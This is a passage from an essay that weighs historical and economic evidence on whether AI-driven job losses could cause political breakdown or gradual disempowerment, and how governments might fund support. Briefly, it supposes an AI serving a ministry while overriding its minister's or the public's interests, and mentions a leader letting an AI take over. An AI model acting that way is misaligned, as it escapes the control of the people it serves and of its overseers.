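*Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) tested whether these austerity measures helped Hitler, using data from four elections in about 100 cities and 1,000 districts. Local politicians might have cut spending most where the economy was already worst, which would make austerity look more harmful than it was. But Brüning imposed many of the cuts nationally, and they fell hardest on cities that had relied most on national funds. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues used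 this earlier reliance to isolate the effect of austerity, and also compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of state borders.

Both methods linked austerity to more Nazi votes. Where austerity was one standard deviation more severe, the Nazi vote share was a quarter to a half of a standard deviation higher. A standard deviation measures how much places typically differ from the average. Cuts to health and welfare had the largest effect. Where these cuts were deeper, death rates rose more and the Nazis gained more votes. Local unemployment had no consistent link with the Nazi vote once the researchers accounted for austerity.

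The timing also fits the austerity explanation. The Nazi vote fell in November 1932, after Brüning's successor had begun to spend more, though the economy was also starting to improve by then. Austerity was one cause among several. In towns whose firms depended on Danatbank, a large bank that failed in 1931, incomes fell by 6 to 8 percentage points more than elsewhere, and the Nazis gained up to 2.5 points more of the vote.

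Financial crises seem especially dangerous. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) studied more than 800 elections in 20 democracies since 1870. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their vote share by about 30 percent on average, for example from 10 percent of the vote to 13. Ordinary recessions had no such effect. On this evidence, AI layoffs that brought down lenders, as in the Citrini scenario, would be more dangerous politically than the same number of layoffs that left lenders sound.

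### Why Britain and the United States held

Britain does not easily fit the view that austerity destroys democracy. In 1931 its government cut unemployment benefit by 10 percent and began means-testing some of the long-term unemployed on their whole household's income. Sailors at Invergordon refused orders over pay cuts, and hunger marchers fought the police in London. Yet the British Union of Fascists never won a seat in Parliament. Britain's slump was much milder than Germany's, and most of the unemployed continued to receive some support. Britain also left the gold standard in 1931, which allowed it to cut interest rates.

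The American slump was as deep as Germany's, and the country had almost no national welfare system when it began. Soldiers drove protesting veterans out of Washington in 1932, and farmers in Iowa blocked roads and threatened judges to stop foreclosures. But voters could replace the government with a moderate alternative, and in 1932 they elected Roosevelt. Socialist and Communist candidates together won less than 3 percent of the vote. King and colleagues cite research that attributes the two countries' different political outcomes to Americans' belief in individual effort, and other work that attributes them to defects in Germany's constitution.

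*Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2013) examined 171 elections in 28 countries. The far right gained more when the economy had been shrinking for several years than after a single bad year. It gained most in countries that had only recently become democracies, already had an extremist party, and made it easy for small parties to enter parliament. Germany met all of these conditions, while Britain and the United States met few.

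Wealth also seems to protect democracies. In *Modernization* (1997), Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975, roughly $18,000 in today's money. The United States is several times richer than that. However, their result is about average income, and AI could raise the average while making most workers poorer. It is also mainly about coups and other sudden breakdowns. In Hungary, which is above that threshold, elected leaders have since weakened democracy gradually.

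### Apathy in Marienthal

In the 1930s, many socialists hoped, and many conservatives feared, that long unemployment would turn workers into revolutionaries. The leader of Austria's Social Democrats suggested that young researchers settle the question in Marienthal, an industrial village near Vienna. According to Migrant Knowledge (2020), the village had a workers' library, clubs and keen readers of left-wing newspapers before its textile mill closed. When the researchers arrived in the autumn of 1931, three quarters of its families lived on unemployment insurance.

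In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel concluded that prolonged unemployment leads to apathy, in which people stop using even the few opportunities they have left. They counted library loans, read diaries, and timed how fast people walked down the main street. Library loans fell by almost half in two years, even though people had far more free time and the library had stopped charging. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main newspaper dropped by about 60 percent. They classed around 70 percent of families as resigned and nearly a quarter as unbroken.

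A study of one village cannot show how unemployed people behave in general. Clavey (2019) points out in *Resiliency or Resignation* that later readers have largely overlooked the study's political origins. The researchers belonged to the socialist movement and were asking whether it could still count on unemployed workers, so they paid particular attention to signs of lost commitment. But the study's finding fits the history of mass unemployment better than the expectation of revolt does, and helps explain why 25 percent unemployment did not bring revolution to the United States.

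Austrian democracy collapsed despite this apathy. Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss shut down parliament in March 1933 and defeated the Social Democrats in a four-day civil war in February 1934. Apathetic workers are unlikely to overthrow a government, but they may also be unwilling to defend a democracy when someone else attacks it. Premise 5 could therefore hold even if the unemployed do not revolt.

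### Greece and Spain after 2010

Greece and Spain are the strongest modern evidence against premise 5. Unemployment passed 25 percent in both countries and stayed above 10 percent for more than a decade, long enough to count as mass unemployment. In 2013, more than half of the young people in their labour forces were unemployed. Both governments also cut spending deeply. Yet elections took place on schedule, losing parties gave up power, and their armies stayed out of politics.

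Several things kept Greece and Spain from collapsing. Families shared what they had, and many unemployed adults lived with parents who owned their homes and drew pensions. European governments and the International Monetary Fund lent Greece almost €290 billion on harsh terms, which kept the state running. More than 400,000 Greeks moved abroad. New parties also gave angry voters a lawful way to vote out the old ones. In Spain, the mostly peaceful protests of 2011 led to the creation of Podemos, a left-wing party that won about a fifth of the vote in 2015.

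The old party systems in Greece and Spain did break down. Greece's centre-left party, Pasok, fell from 44 percent of the vote in 2009 to 5 percent in 2015, and the combined share of Spain's two main parties fell from 84 percent in 2008 to 51 percent in 2015. Golden Dawn, a Greek neo-Nazi party, rose from 0.3 percent to 7 percent. Its members attacked immigrants, and one of them murdered the anti-fascist rapper Pavlos Fyssas in 2013. The party lost all its seats in 2019, and a court ruled the following year that its leaders had run a criminal organization.

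Three bank workers died when protesters set fire to their branch in Athens in May 2010. Suicides in Greece rose by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2013, from a low level by European standards. Trust in the Greek parliament fell to around one person in ten. These harms are close to what the definition of social collapse calls severe hardship, but they do not meet the definition of collapse itself.

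Some of what helped Greece and Spain might not be available in a crisis caused by AI. An unemployed Spanish engineer could look for work in Germany, just as a farm labourer in 1830 could look in a nearby town. If AI displaced office workers in every rich country at once, few would have anywhere to go. Parents who had lost their own jobs would also be less able to help their children. But a country with a booming AI industry would have far more money to support people than Greece did, and would not need foreign lenders' permission to spend it.

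### Spending cuts across Europe

The protests in Greece and Spain fit a pattern seen in Europe since the First World War, in which unrest tends to be higher when governments cut spending. Ponticelli and Voth (2020), in *Austerity and anarchy*, counted riots, demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. Countries averaged about 1.4 incidents a year when public spending was rising, 2.7 when it fell by more than 3 percent of GDP, and about 4 when it fell by 5 percent or more.

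Weak growth mattered less than spending cuts. They estimate that in a country of 10 million people whose economy is shrinking by 2 percent, raising the cuts from 1 to 10 percent of GDP increases the expected number of incidents from 0.1 to 0.7 a year. If the cuts stay at 1 percent but the economy shrinks by 10 percent, the number rises only to 0.27. Tax rises had little effect. In the better data available after 1970, the link with spending cuts held even after they accounted for changes in unemployment.

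Governments often cut spending because the economy is in trouble, so Ponticelli and Voth also looked at cuts that seemed to follow the example of neighbouring countries. These cuts had a much larger effect on unrest. The estimate depends on the assumption that neighbours' cuts affected unrest in a country only by influencing that country's own policy, which is hard to verify.

Most of the additional incidents were strikes, demonstrations and riots. A peaceful protest by 100 people counts as an incident, so the totals are a much better measure of discontent than of the risk of collapse. The link also appeared only in democracies, perhaps because people in autocracies were afraid to protest.

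Evidence from Germany and Europe as a whole suggests that premises 4 and 5 are closely connected. Unrest is much less likely if a government replaces lost income than if it cuts support to balance its budget. The pressure to cut could be strong if AI shrinks wage tax revenue.

### Votes and polarization

Automation in recent decades has mostly displaced workers too slowly to set off a crisis, but it has changed how people vote. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. To measure each voter's exposure to robots, they estimated what job that person would probably have had before robots spread, how easily machines could do that job, and how quickly the country adopted robots. They didn't rely on current jobs because someone whom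 robots pushed out of a factory may now work in a shop.

People with greater exposure were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers accounted for attitudes to immigration and tradition. In related work on 14 countries, the same researchers found that exposed people were also less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics.

Competition from imports had similar effects in the United States. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) compared areas more and less exposed to competition from Chinese goods, much as Autor, Dorn and Hanson had done for jobs. The more exposed areas moved towards Republicans in presidential elections and watched more conservative television news. In Congress, exposed districts where most people were white became more likely to elect a conservative Republican, while those where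 most people belonged to minorities became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. The same shock pushed these groups in opposite directions, which would make it harder for them to agree on help for the people affected.

These effects are small but can decide a close election. In an earlier note, the same economists calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 if Chinese imports had grown half as fast. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) concluded in *Political machinery* that the three states would also have voted for Clinton if exposure to robots had not grown in the years before the election. Donald Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, so many other small changes could also have reversed the result.

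The danger to democracy is indirect, because voters who have lost faith in the established parties may elect leaders who then weaken courts, the press or elections. The studies of robots and imports show that job losses can shift votes, but they do not measure how often those shifts lead to weaker institutions.

### Deaths of despair

Anne Case and Angus Deaton, economists at Princeton, use the term "deaths of despair" for deaths from suicide, drug overdose and alcoholic liver disease. These causes killed about 158,000 Americans in 2018, up from 65,000 in 1995, and the increase was concentrated among people without a university degree. They blame the increase on the long decline of working-class life, including the loss of good jobs, marriages and communities, and on a health system that made opioid painkillers widely available.

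Studies of local job losses support part of this account. Venkataramani and colleagues (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2020) compared manufacturing counties where a car assembly plant closed with similar counties where none did. Five years after a closure, deaths from opioid overdoses were 85 percent higher than they would otherwise have been, or about 8.6 more a year per 100,000 working-age adults. In *Death by Robots?* (2022), O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani estimated that one more robot per thousand workers led to about eight more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54.

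Other economists think the supply of drugs explains most of the national increase. *Drivers of the fatal drug epidemic* (Christopher Ruhm, 2019) found that changes in local economic conditions accounted for less than a tenth of the rise in drug deaths between 1999 and 2015. Overdose deaths also grew more slowly in states whose strict prescription rules had discouraged the maker of OxyContin, a powerful opioid, from marketing it there. European countries lost factory jobs too, mostly without a comparable epidemic.

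Both sides could be right, since a plant closure is likely to lead to more deaths where dangerous drugs are easy to get. The number of deaths from AI unemployment would therefore depend heavily on conditions other than job losses. Deaths of despair are also closer to what happened in Marienthal than to a revolt, because they can devastate a community for decades without threatening the state.

### Whether jobless professionals are different

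Most of this evidence is about factory and farm workers, whereas AI threatens office workers first. Professionals vote more often than other people, know how to organize, and often live in capital cities. They may be better at winning help from the state, which would make premise 4 less likely, or better at leading a revolt if they don't get that help.

Filipe Campante and Davin Chor (2012), in *Why Was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?*, argue that education without good jobs encourages political protest. Schooling gives people the skills and interest to take part in politics, and those with poor job prospects give up less by spending time on it. In Tunisia, where the Arab Spring began, unemployment among graduates was nearly twice the national rate in 2010. But Mohamed Bouazizi, whose suicide set off the protests, was a street vendor without a degree, although early reports called him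 a graduate. The protesters also had no way to vote out the dictatorship they brought down.

In a 2010 review of about 30 statistical studies, Gudrun Østby and Henrik Urdal found that countries with more schooling generally had less civil conflict. In Spain, academics founded the party Podemos and entered parliament. In Germany, white-collar employees were no more likely than the average voter to support the Nazis, according to King and colleagues. However, the Nazi students' league took control of the national student union in 1931, when graduates had dismal prospects.

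The best-known theory of educated revolt comes from Peter Turchin, a scientist who looks for mathematical patterns in history. He calls it "elite overproduction": a society produces more people who expect wealth or power than it has positions for, and some of the losers turn against the system and recruit the discontented poor. His measure of the danger, which builds on work by the sociologist Jack Goldstone, multiplies three things:

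political stress = hardship among the population × competition among elites × financial weakness of the state

If any of the three is close to zero, so is the total. Severe AI job losses could raise all of them by reducing pay, eliminating professional jobs and shrinking wage tax revenue. Turchin predicted in 2010 that instability in the United States would peak around 2020, and many readers thought that year's riots and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol proved him right.

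The theory is weaker than this success suggests. Turchin has measured elite competition by the number of lawyers, the cost of university and the number of very rich people, and with so many measures to choose from, a researcher can usually find one that fits. The historian Bret Devereaux objects that for most past societies the necessary figures do not exist, so the results depend on researchers' guesses. A single prediction about one country is also a weak test, especially since a pandemic and a police killing contributed to the unrest of 2020. Canada appears to be a counterexample, because about two thirds of its young adults have a college or university qualification, one of the highest shares in the world, and it has had little political violence.

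Mass unemployment from AI would also differ from the cases Turchin studies, because AI would take jobs from people who already had them. An established accountant with a mortgage and children has more to lose from disorder than a student who never found a first job. The current hiring gap mainly affects young people, who are more likely to protest, but they are a much smaller group than the professionals who would lose their jobs in a severe scenario.

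## What happens to citizens' power when the state no longer needs their work

In the slower version of the argument, people may lose their influence without the riots or votes for extreme parties that would warn a government something is wrong. The economy grows, elections take place and most people have enough to live on, but governments and companies stop needing them, and over decades they lose their influence over both. If a government later cuts the support they receive, they have no way to stop it.

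### What governments get from their citizens

Governments need people to earn and spend, because they tax income and purchases. They also need soldiers to fight wars, and police and officials willing to carry out orders. Workers can also strike. This gives ordinary people some leverage, even where they can't vote.

Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found in *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) that countries that raised mass armies in the First World War increased taxes on the highest incomes much more than countries that stayed out. They argue that people who had to risk their lives could demand that the rich pay their share. A government that fought with drones would face less of this pressure.

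*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives a much older example. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large armies of foot soldiers, and power became less concentrated. AI could work like bronze if only a few governments and companies can afford the best systems. Drago and Laine also mention that cheap drones might instead help rebels.

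### Who would lose power

Drago and Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money or can threaten their hold on power. A government that taxes wages gets back some of what it spends on schools. If AI did the work and AI companies paid the taxes, educating a child would bring the government no extra revenue. A country that taxed its AI industry to give everyone an income might also fall behind a rival that didn't. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that many economists think afflicts countries rich in oil or minerals.

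Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make a broader claim in their position paper *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). People control institutions directly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because institutions can't function without them. The paper argues that AI could weaken both kinds of control in the economy, the state and culture, and that each loss could lead to others. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could spend their profits on lobbying for looser rules, while AI-written media persuaded voters to let machines make more decisions.

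The two works differ over who would lose power. Drago and Laine mostly expect a small group of people to stay in charge while everyone else depends on their goodwill. Kulveit and colleagues think even presidents and chief executives could lose control, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not prevent this. For instance, an AI that faithfully served a ministry might put the ministry's interests above those of the minister or the public.

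Critics doubt that elites would lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed online critique, accepts that power could become extremely concentrated but argues that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could coordinate to keep control, especially if truthful AI advisers warned them of the danger. A reader commenting on the online version of *Gradual Disempowerment* also predicts concentrated power rather than "complete disempowerment".

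Kulveit replied that people can keep power formally after losing it in practice. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say over how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that British kings lost their power more through violent struggle than gradual drift. Parliament's supporters executed one king and drove out another, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to those who resisted.

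This dispute makes little difference to most citizens, because they lose their influence in both accounts. If a few people ruled and voters could no longer remove them, that would count as political breakdown under premise 5.

### The comparison with oil states

Oil states are the nearest thing to a test of the argument, since their governments can live on income that most citizens do nothing to produce. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. He found tentative support for three explanations:

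- Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy loyalty.
- They can spend more on internal security.
- Fewer of their people move into industrial and service jobs, and so fewer push for democracy.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil states may have been undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil, so comparing them with other countries can mislead. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, in some cases from as early as 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and many of the tests suggested the opposite.

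Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to make dictatorships less likely to become democracies only in the 1970s, once governments took control of the industry. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. If this is right, the effect depends on who receives the money. A privately owned AI industry might give rulers less money to buy loyalty with, as foreign-owned oil once did, though its owners could become powerful themselves.

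Oil also seems to do less harm in countries that were democratic before they found it. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil in 1969. It invests the income in a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. But citizens of a rich state can also live comfortably without having much power. The Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits, but allow them much less say in government than Norway does.

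Citizens can also end up with neither political power nor much benefit from the state's wealth. Oman and Equatorial Guinea, both ruled by autocrats, earned similar amounts from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 per person a year. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine quote, attribute such differences to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion when he took power in 1970, so he had a strong reason to win people over.

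The Gulf states also show that economic usefulness alone does not give people power. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work, yet they have few rights. Citizens, whose work the state needs much less, receive most of the benefits. Citizenship and rulers' fear of revolt explain this difference better than economic usefulness does. This counts against the simplest version of the argument, in which people's power depends only on how much the state needs their work.

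### Why elites shared power

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), by Acemoglu and James Robinson, also uses fear of revolt to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote. In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that can revolt only occasionally, such as during a slump or after a lost war. The elite can promise to share its wealth, but the poor know it will stop paying once the danger has passed. Giving them the vote makes the promise believable, because voters can then set taxes every year.

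In a simplified version of the model, the elite can pay each poor household an amount T in any year, and revolt is possible in a share q of years. People value a payment next year at β times the same payment today. When revolt is possible,

value of a promise = T × [1 + βq ÷ (1 − β)]

value of the vote = T ÷ (1 − β)

Suppose T is $1,000 and β is 0.9, and a revolt would be worth $6,000 to a poor household after subtracting the damage. The vote is worth $10,000. If revolt is possible in one year out of ten, the promise is worth only $1,900, so the elite must extend the vote to prevent a revolt. The promise is worth $8,200 if revolt is possible in eight years out of ten, because the poor will soon be able to threaten the elite again. The elite can then keep power by paying. The model therefore predicts that elites give up power when the threat of revolt is serious but rare.

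Some historical evidence supports the model. The Captain Swing riots helped reformers win the British election of 1831. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014) that European governments were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in nearby countries. But Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that much of the British elite wanted reform for its own reasons, because politicians who had to win over more voters would spend less on favours and more on public services such as sanitation.

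In this model, an elite that already ruled alone would have no reason to share money or power if AI made revolt impossible. Drago and Laine think this could happen, because AI surveillance could detect almost any threat and autonomous weapons could defeat an uprising. They add that a regime could buy off its people when threatened and later return to repression.

The prediction for existing democracies is less clear. The 2000 model assumes that elites can't take the vote back. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), Acemoglu and Robinson let the elite stage a coup, which it does if it would lose less from the coup than from the taxes it would otherwise pay. AI could make coups easier, since fewer soldiers would have to cooperate. Taxes on the elite could also rise, because more people would need support. But if AI made the elite vastly richer, the elite could support everyone with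 a small share of its income and would have less reason to risk a coup.

Partly for this reason, the worst outcomes seem less likely than a loss of power. Drago and Laine warn that people might be unable to earn enough to live on and that nobody would help them. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that huge numbers would die of starvation or similar causes.

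### Voters without jobs

In a democracy, people keep the vote when they lose their jobs. Most pensioners, for example, do no paid work, yet politicians rarely dare to cut their benefits. In the 2020 US presidential election, about three quarters of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with about half of those aged 18 to 24. Since the early 2010s, British governments have usually raised the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth or 2.5 percent.

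Pensioners' political strength shows that people who don't work can have power while democracy functions, but not that democracy would keep functioning if the state needed hardly anyone's work. Pensioners also live among workers who expect to retire one day, and many voters feel that pensioners earned their benefits by working.

Legal rights can also disappear. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904, after the state imposed new voting rules designed to exclude them. Its farms still depended heavily on Black workers, but their economic value did not protect their votes, so losing that value might matter less than Drago and Laine suppose. Having a legal right to vote was not enough either, because that right lasted only while other people were willing to enforce it.

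### Shares in the AI economy

People could also keep some power by owning part of the AI economy. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. AI could invest for them, and governments could tax the gains. Kulveit answers that property and taxation depend on the state, so people would rely on it even more. A worker who loses her savings can start again from her wages, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or public payments would have no wages to fall back on if that income stopped.

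A co-author added that most people in the United States and Canada at the time had no legal way to invest in leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if many people owned shares in AI companies, they could receive an income without gaining much influence. The public can invest in Meta, for example, which also develops AI, but Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes through a special class of shares.

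David Duvenaud, another co-author, notes that owning the old sources of wealth may not help either. The English aristocracy owned most of the land before the Industrial Revolution and had excellent political connections, but much of the new industrial wealth went to others. Still, aristocrats kept a lot of property and influence for generations. Most people today would start with far less, since the poorer half of a society generally owns little.

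### Whether people would resist in time

A gradual change should give people time to respond, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that society will understand the problem much better once it begins and can use AI to help solve it. That is a good reason not to settle on detailed remedies now, but people might lose their leverage before they notice much harm. Another of Kulveit's co-authors replies that competition could also push leaders into bad bargains. A leader might accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards, and rivals might have to make similar deals to keep up.

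Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any organized opposition. In their account, every feedback loop makes the problem worse, whereas in earlier periods of technological change people also resisted and changed how others used the technology. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a major social conflict before the technology arrives. This possibility makes a quiet slide less likely. People who resisted early would have more leverage than those who waited, but society could still break down because the conflict itself could be violent.

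### What would count as evidence

All of this could happen without high unemployment. In Restrepo's model of AGI, labour's share of income falls towards zero while people still have paid jobs. They might work as potters, waiters or musicians, but the government would lose little revenue if they stopped. Others might retire early or live on public payments without looking for work, so they wouldn't count as unemployed. The unemployment rate would therefore be a poor measure of how much a government depends on people's work.

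Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provided about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. A large shift from taxes on wages to taxes on AI companies would be a warning sign, but not proof that citizens had lost power. Norway, for example, gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil and is still one of the world's strongest democracies.

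Better evidence would come from what governments do when the public and the wealthy disagree. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed US policy changes from 1981 to 2002. Once they accounted for what the affluent and interest groups wanted, average citizens' views had almost no effect. But in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90 percent of the issues in the same data, and that the rich got their way on only slightly more than half of the rest. It would support the argument if the wealthy began to win a large majority of these disagreements as labour's share of income fell.

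Governments might also spend less on schools and health care even as their revenue grew, and strikers might stop winning concessions because employers could carry on without them. If public services and voters' influence held up in countries where labour's share of national income had fallen far, that would count against the argument. No country has yet provided such a test for AI. US workers still receive more than half of national income, so the government has strong financial reasons to care whether they can work.

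## Whether governments could support people without jobs

Premise 4 of the argument for collapse is that governments fail to replace the income people lose. In most models where AI displaces many workers, the economy also grows quickly, so the money to support them would exist. It is much less certain that a government would collect that money and pay it out in time.

### The cost of compensating office workers

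Korinek and colleagues calculated this cost for their extreme scenario, in which unemployment reaches 11.9 percent by the start of 2030. The table applies their figures to an economy whose GDP would be 100 without AI.

| | Without AI | Extreme scenario | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in cognitive occupations | 37.4 | 25.8 | −11.6 |
| Pay in other occupations | 22.6 | 34.0 | +11.4 |
| Income of capital owners | 40.0 | 72.6 | +32.6 |
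| GDP | 100 | 132.4 | +32.4 |

Cognitive workers' total pay falls 31 percent, because companies employ 21.5 percent fewer of them and at lower wages. Builders, cooks and other workers gain almost as much as cognitive workers lose, so nearly all of the increase in GDP goes to capital owners. Replacing the 11.6 that cognitive workers lose would take about 9 percent of the larger GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. Everyone else would still have an extra 20.8.

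The 9 percent would restore the group's total income, but the government would also have to get the money to the right people. If every cognitive worker received 31 percent of their former pay, those who kept their jobs would be better off than without AI, while those with no job would have less than a third of their old income.

Weaker AI could make compensation harder to afford. In Korinek and colleagues' variant with scarce capital, GDP rises by only 7.2 percent, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of that gain, compared with 36 percent in the extreme scenario. The winners would probably resist much harder if they had to give up that much of the gain. Korinek and colleagues also point out that no government has made transfers on this scale in response to new technology, and that the regions hurt by Chinese imports mostly went uncompensated.

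### A tax system built on wages

About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). Payroll taxes bring in 36 percent of the total and individual income taxes 49 percent, and about four fifths of the income tax comes from wages and pensions. Korinek serves unpaid on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

The government taxes income from capital more lightly than income from work. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) assume a federal rate of about 15 percent on the capital income that AI generates, while the richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9 percent on all their income.

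If the government takes 25 percent of wages and 15 percent of capital income, its revenue in the extreme scenario rises from 21 to 25.8 but falls as a share of GDP, from 21 to 19.5 percent. The extra 4.8 would pay for about two fifths of the compensation. Raising the tax on capital income to about 24 percent, close to the rate on wages, would pay for all of it. But this assumes that no other spending grows and that investors don't respond to the higher tax. They probably would respond, since the scenario depends on them building 56 percent more capital because returns are high.

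ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes taxes on AI, thinks the danger to tax revenue is exaggerated. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) estimates that labour's share of income would have to fall from 57 to 52 percent in a single year before revenue fell. The share stayed mostly between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023, as ITIF (2026) notes elsewhere. This is a good argument against expecting revenue to collapse, but a government with millions more people to support would need revenue to grow a great deal.

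Growth would help public finances in other ways. In Dynan and colleagues' most disruptive scenario, productivity growth is one percentage point a year faster and all the extra income goes to rich owners of capital. Federal debt after 30 years is lower than official projections by 49 percent of GDP. It would be lower by 94 percent of GDP if well-paid workers shared the gain, because the government taxes wages more heavily than income from capital. Much of the improvement comes from spending on benefits and public services growing more slowly than the economy, which voters might not accept.

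Korinek and Lockwood would rely more on taxing consumption. People eventually spend both their wages and their wealth, so a constant consumption tax reaches both without making investment less attractive. To protect poorer people, the government could pay part of the revenue back as an equal sum for everyone. Korinek and Lockwood also favour taxing economic rents, meaning profits beyond what an investor needed to go ahead. If an investor would have built a data centre for a return of 8 percent and earns 30 percent, the government could tax much of the difference without deterring the investment.

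A consumption tax collects little from owners while they save most of their income, and their wealth and political influence could keep growing. It would collect even less from AI companies that ran themselves and reinvested everything. For that distant case, *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) proposes a yearly tax on the AI systems' capital. In the paper's simplest model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. A higher rate would give people more now but leave less capital to grow.

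Several politicians want to tax tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Korinek and Lockwood accept such a tax on consumers' use of chatbots but not on factories' use of AI, where it would discourage investment. For the same reason, they oppose taxes on robots and computing power until AI dominates the economy. A tax meant to slow layoffs, like the one in the layoff trap, would have to apply to businesses.

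A fixed charge per token would also be hard to set. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) reports two objections: AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens, and the price of a token has been falling about 200-fold a year. A tax on revenue avoids both problems, and Amodei has suggested a rate of 3 percent.

### Profits that go abroad

Higher taxes on capital raise less money if investors can move their capital abroad. Dynan and colleagues note that a country acting alone would collect less and lose more growth than one that coordinated with others. Unlike most countries, the United States is at least home to many of the companies that would make the profits.

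Suppose a British firm spends £50 million a year on staff. In a typical rich country, taxes on labour take about a third of that, or £17 million. The firm then replaces the staff with a £30 million AI service from an American company. Its profit rises by £20 million, on which Britain collects £5 million at its 25 percent corporation tax rate. The firm deducts the £30 million fee as a business expense, so it pays no corporation tax on that money. Unless the former employees find other work, Britain loses £12 million in revenue and has more people to support.

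In Wossnig's simulation of this case, taxes on corporate profits, robots and computing power mostly miss the fees that go abroad, while a levy on domestic AI sales or on payments leaving the country does reach them. A 10 percent levy would bring in £3 million in the example, so Britain would still collect less than half as much as before. Foreign owners in the simulation also reinvest their income and eventually own about 70 percent of the country's capital. The 70 percent figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions, but the problem of deductible fees does not.

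Such levies also work only if other governments tolerate them. Canada dropped its digital services tax in 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Poorer countries would start with less revenue and have fewer ways to distribute it. Anthropic cites an International Labour Organization estimate that only 52 percent of the world's population has any social protection.

### How fast the United States acted in 2020

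The pandemic showed that a government can replace lost income quickly. US unemployment rose from 3.5 percent in February 2020 to nearly 15 percent in April. Trump signed a $2.2 trillion relief law on 27 March, two weeks after declaring a national emergency. The law gave most adults $1,200, added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, and extended those benefits to self-employed and gig workers. Government payments to households rose by about $1.1 trillion from 2019 to 2020, an increase equal to about 5 percent of GDP.

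Poverty fell from 11.8 percent in 2019 to 9.1 percent in 2020 on the Census Bureau's supplemental measure, which counts taxes and benefits, despite the worst job losses since the 1930s. The official measure, which leaves out the $1,200 stimulus payments, rose from 10.5 to 11.4 percent. Using bank records, Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and colleagues found that in the first months, unemployed people who received benefits spent about 10 percent more than before, while those still waiting for benefits cut their spending by about 20 percent. Prompt payments can therefore prevent layoffs from causing the fall in demand that premise 3 requires.

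The delays came largely from old computer systems. Congress chose a flat $600 partly because many states could not quickly calculate a percentage of each worker's wage, and most recipients received more than they had earned at work. According to Anthropic's framework, some states took months to put emergency extensions into effect and paid out billions of dollars in error. States could fix these systems before a crisis.

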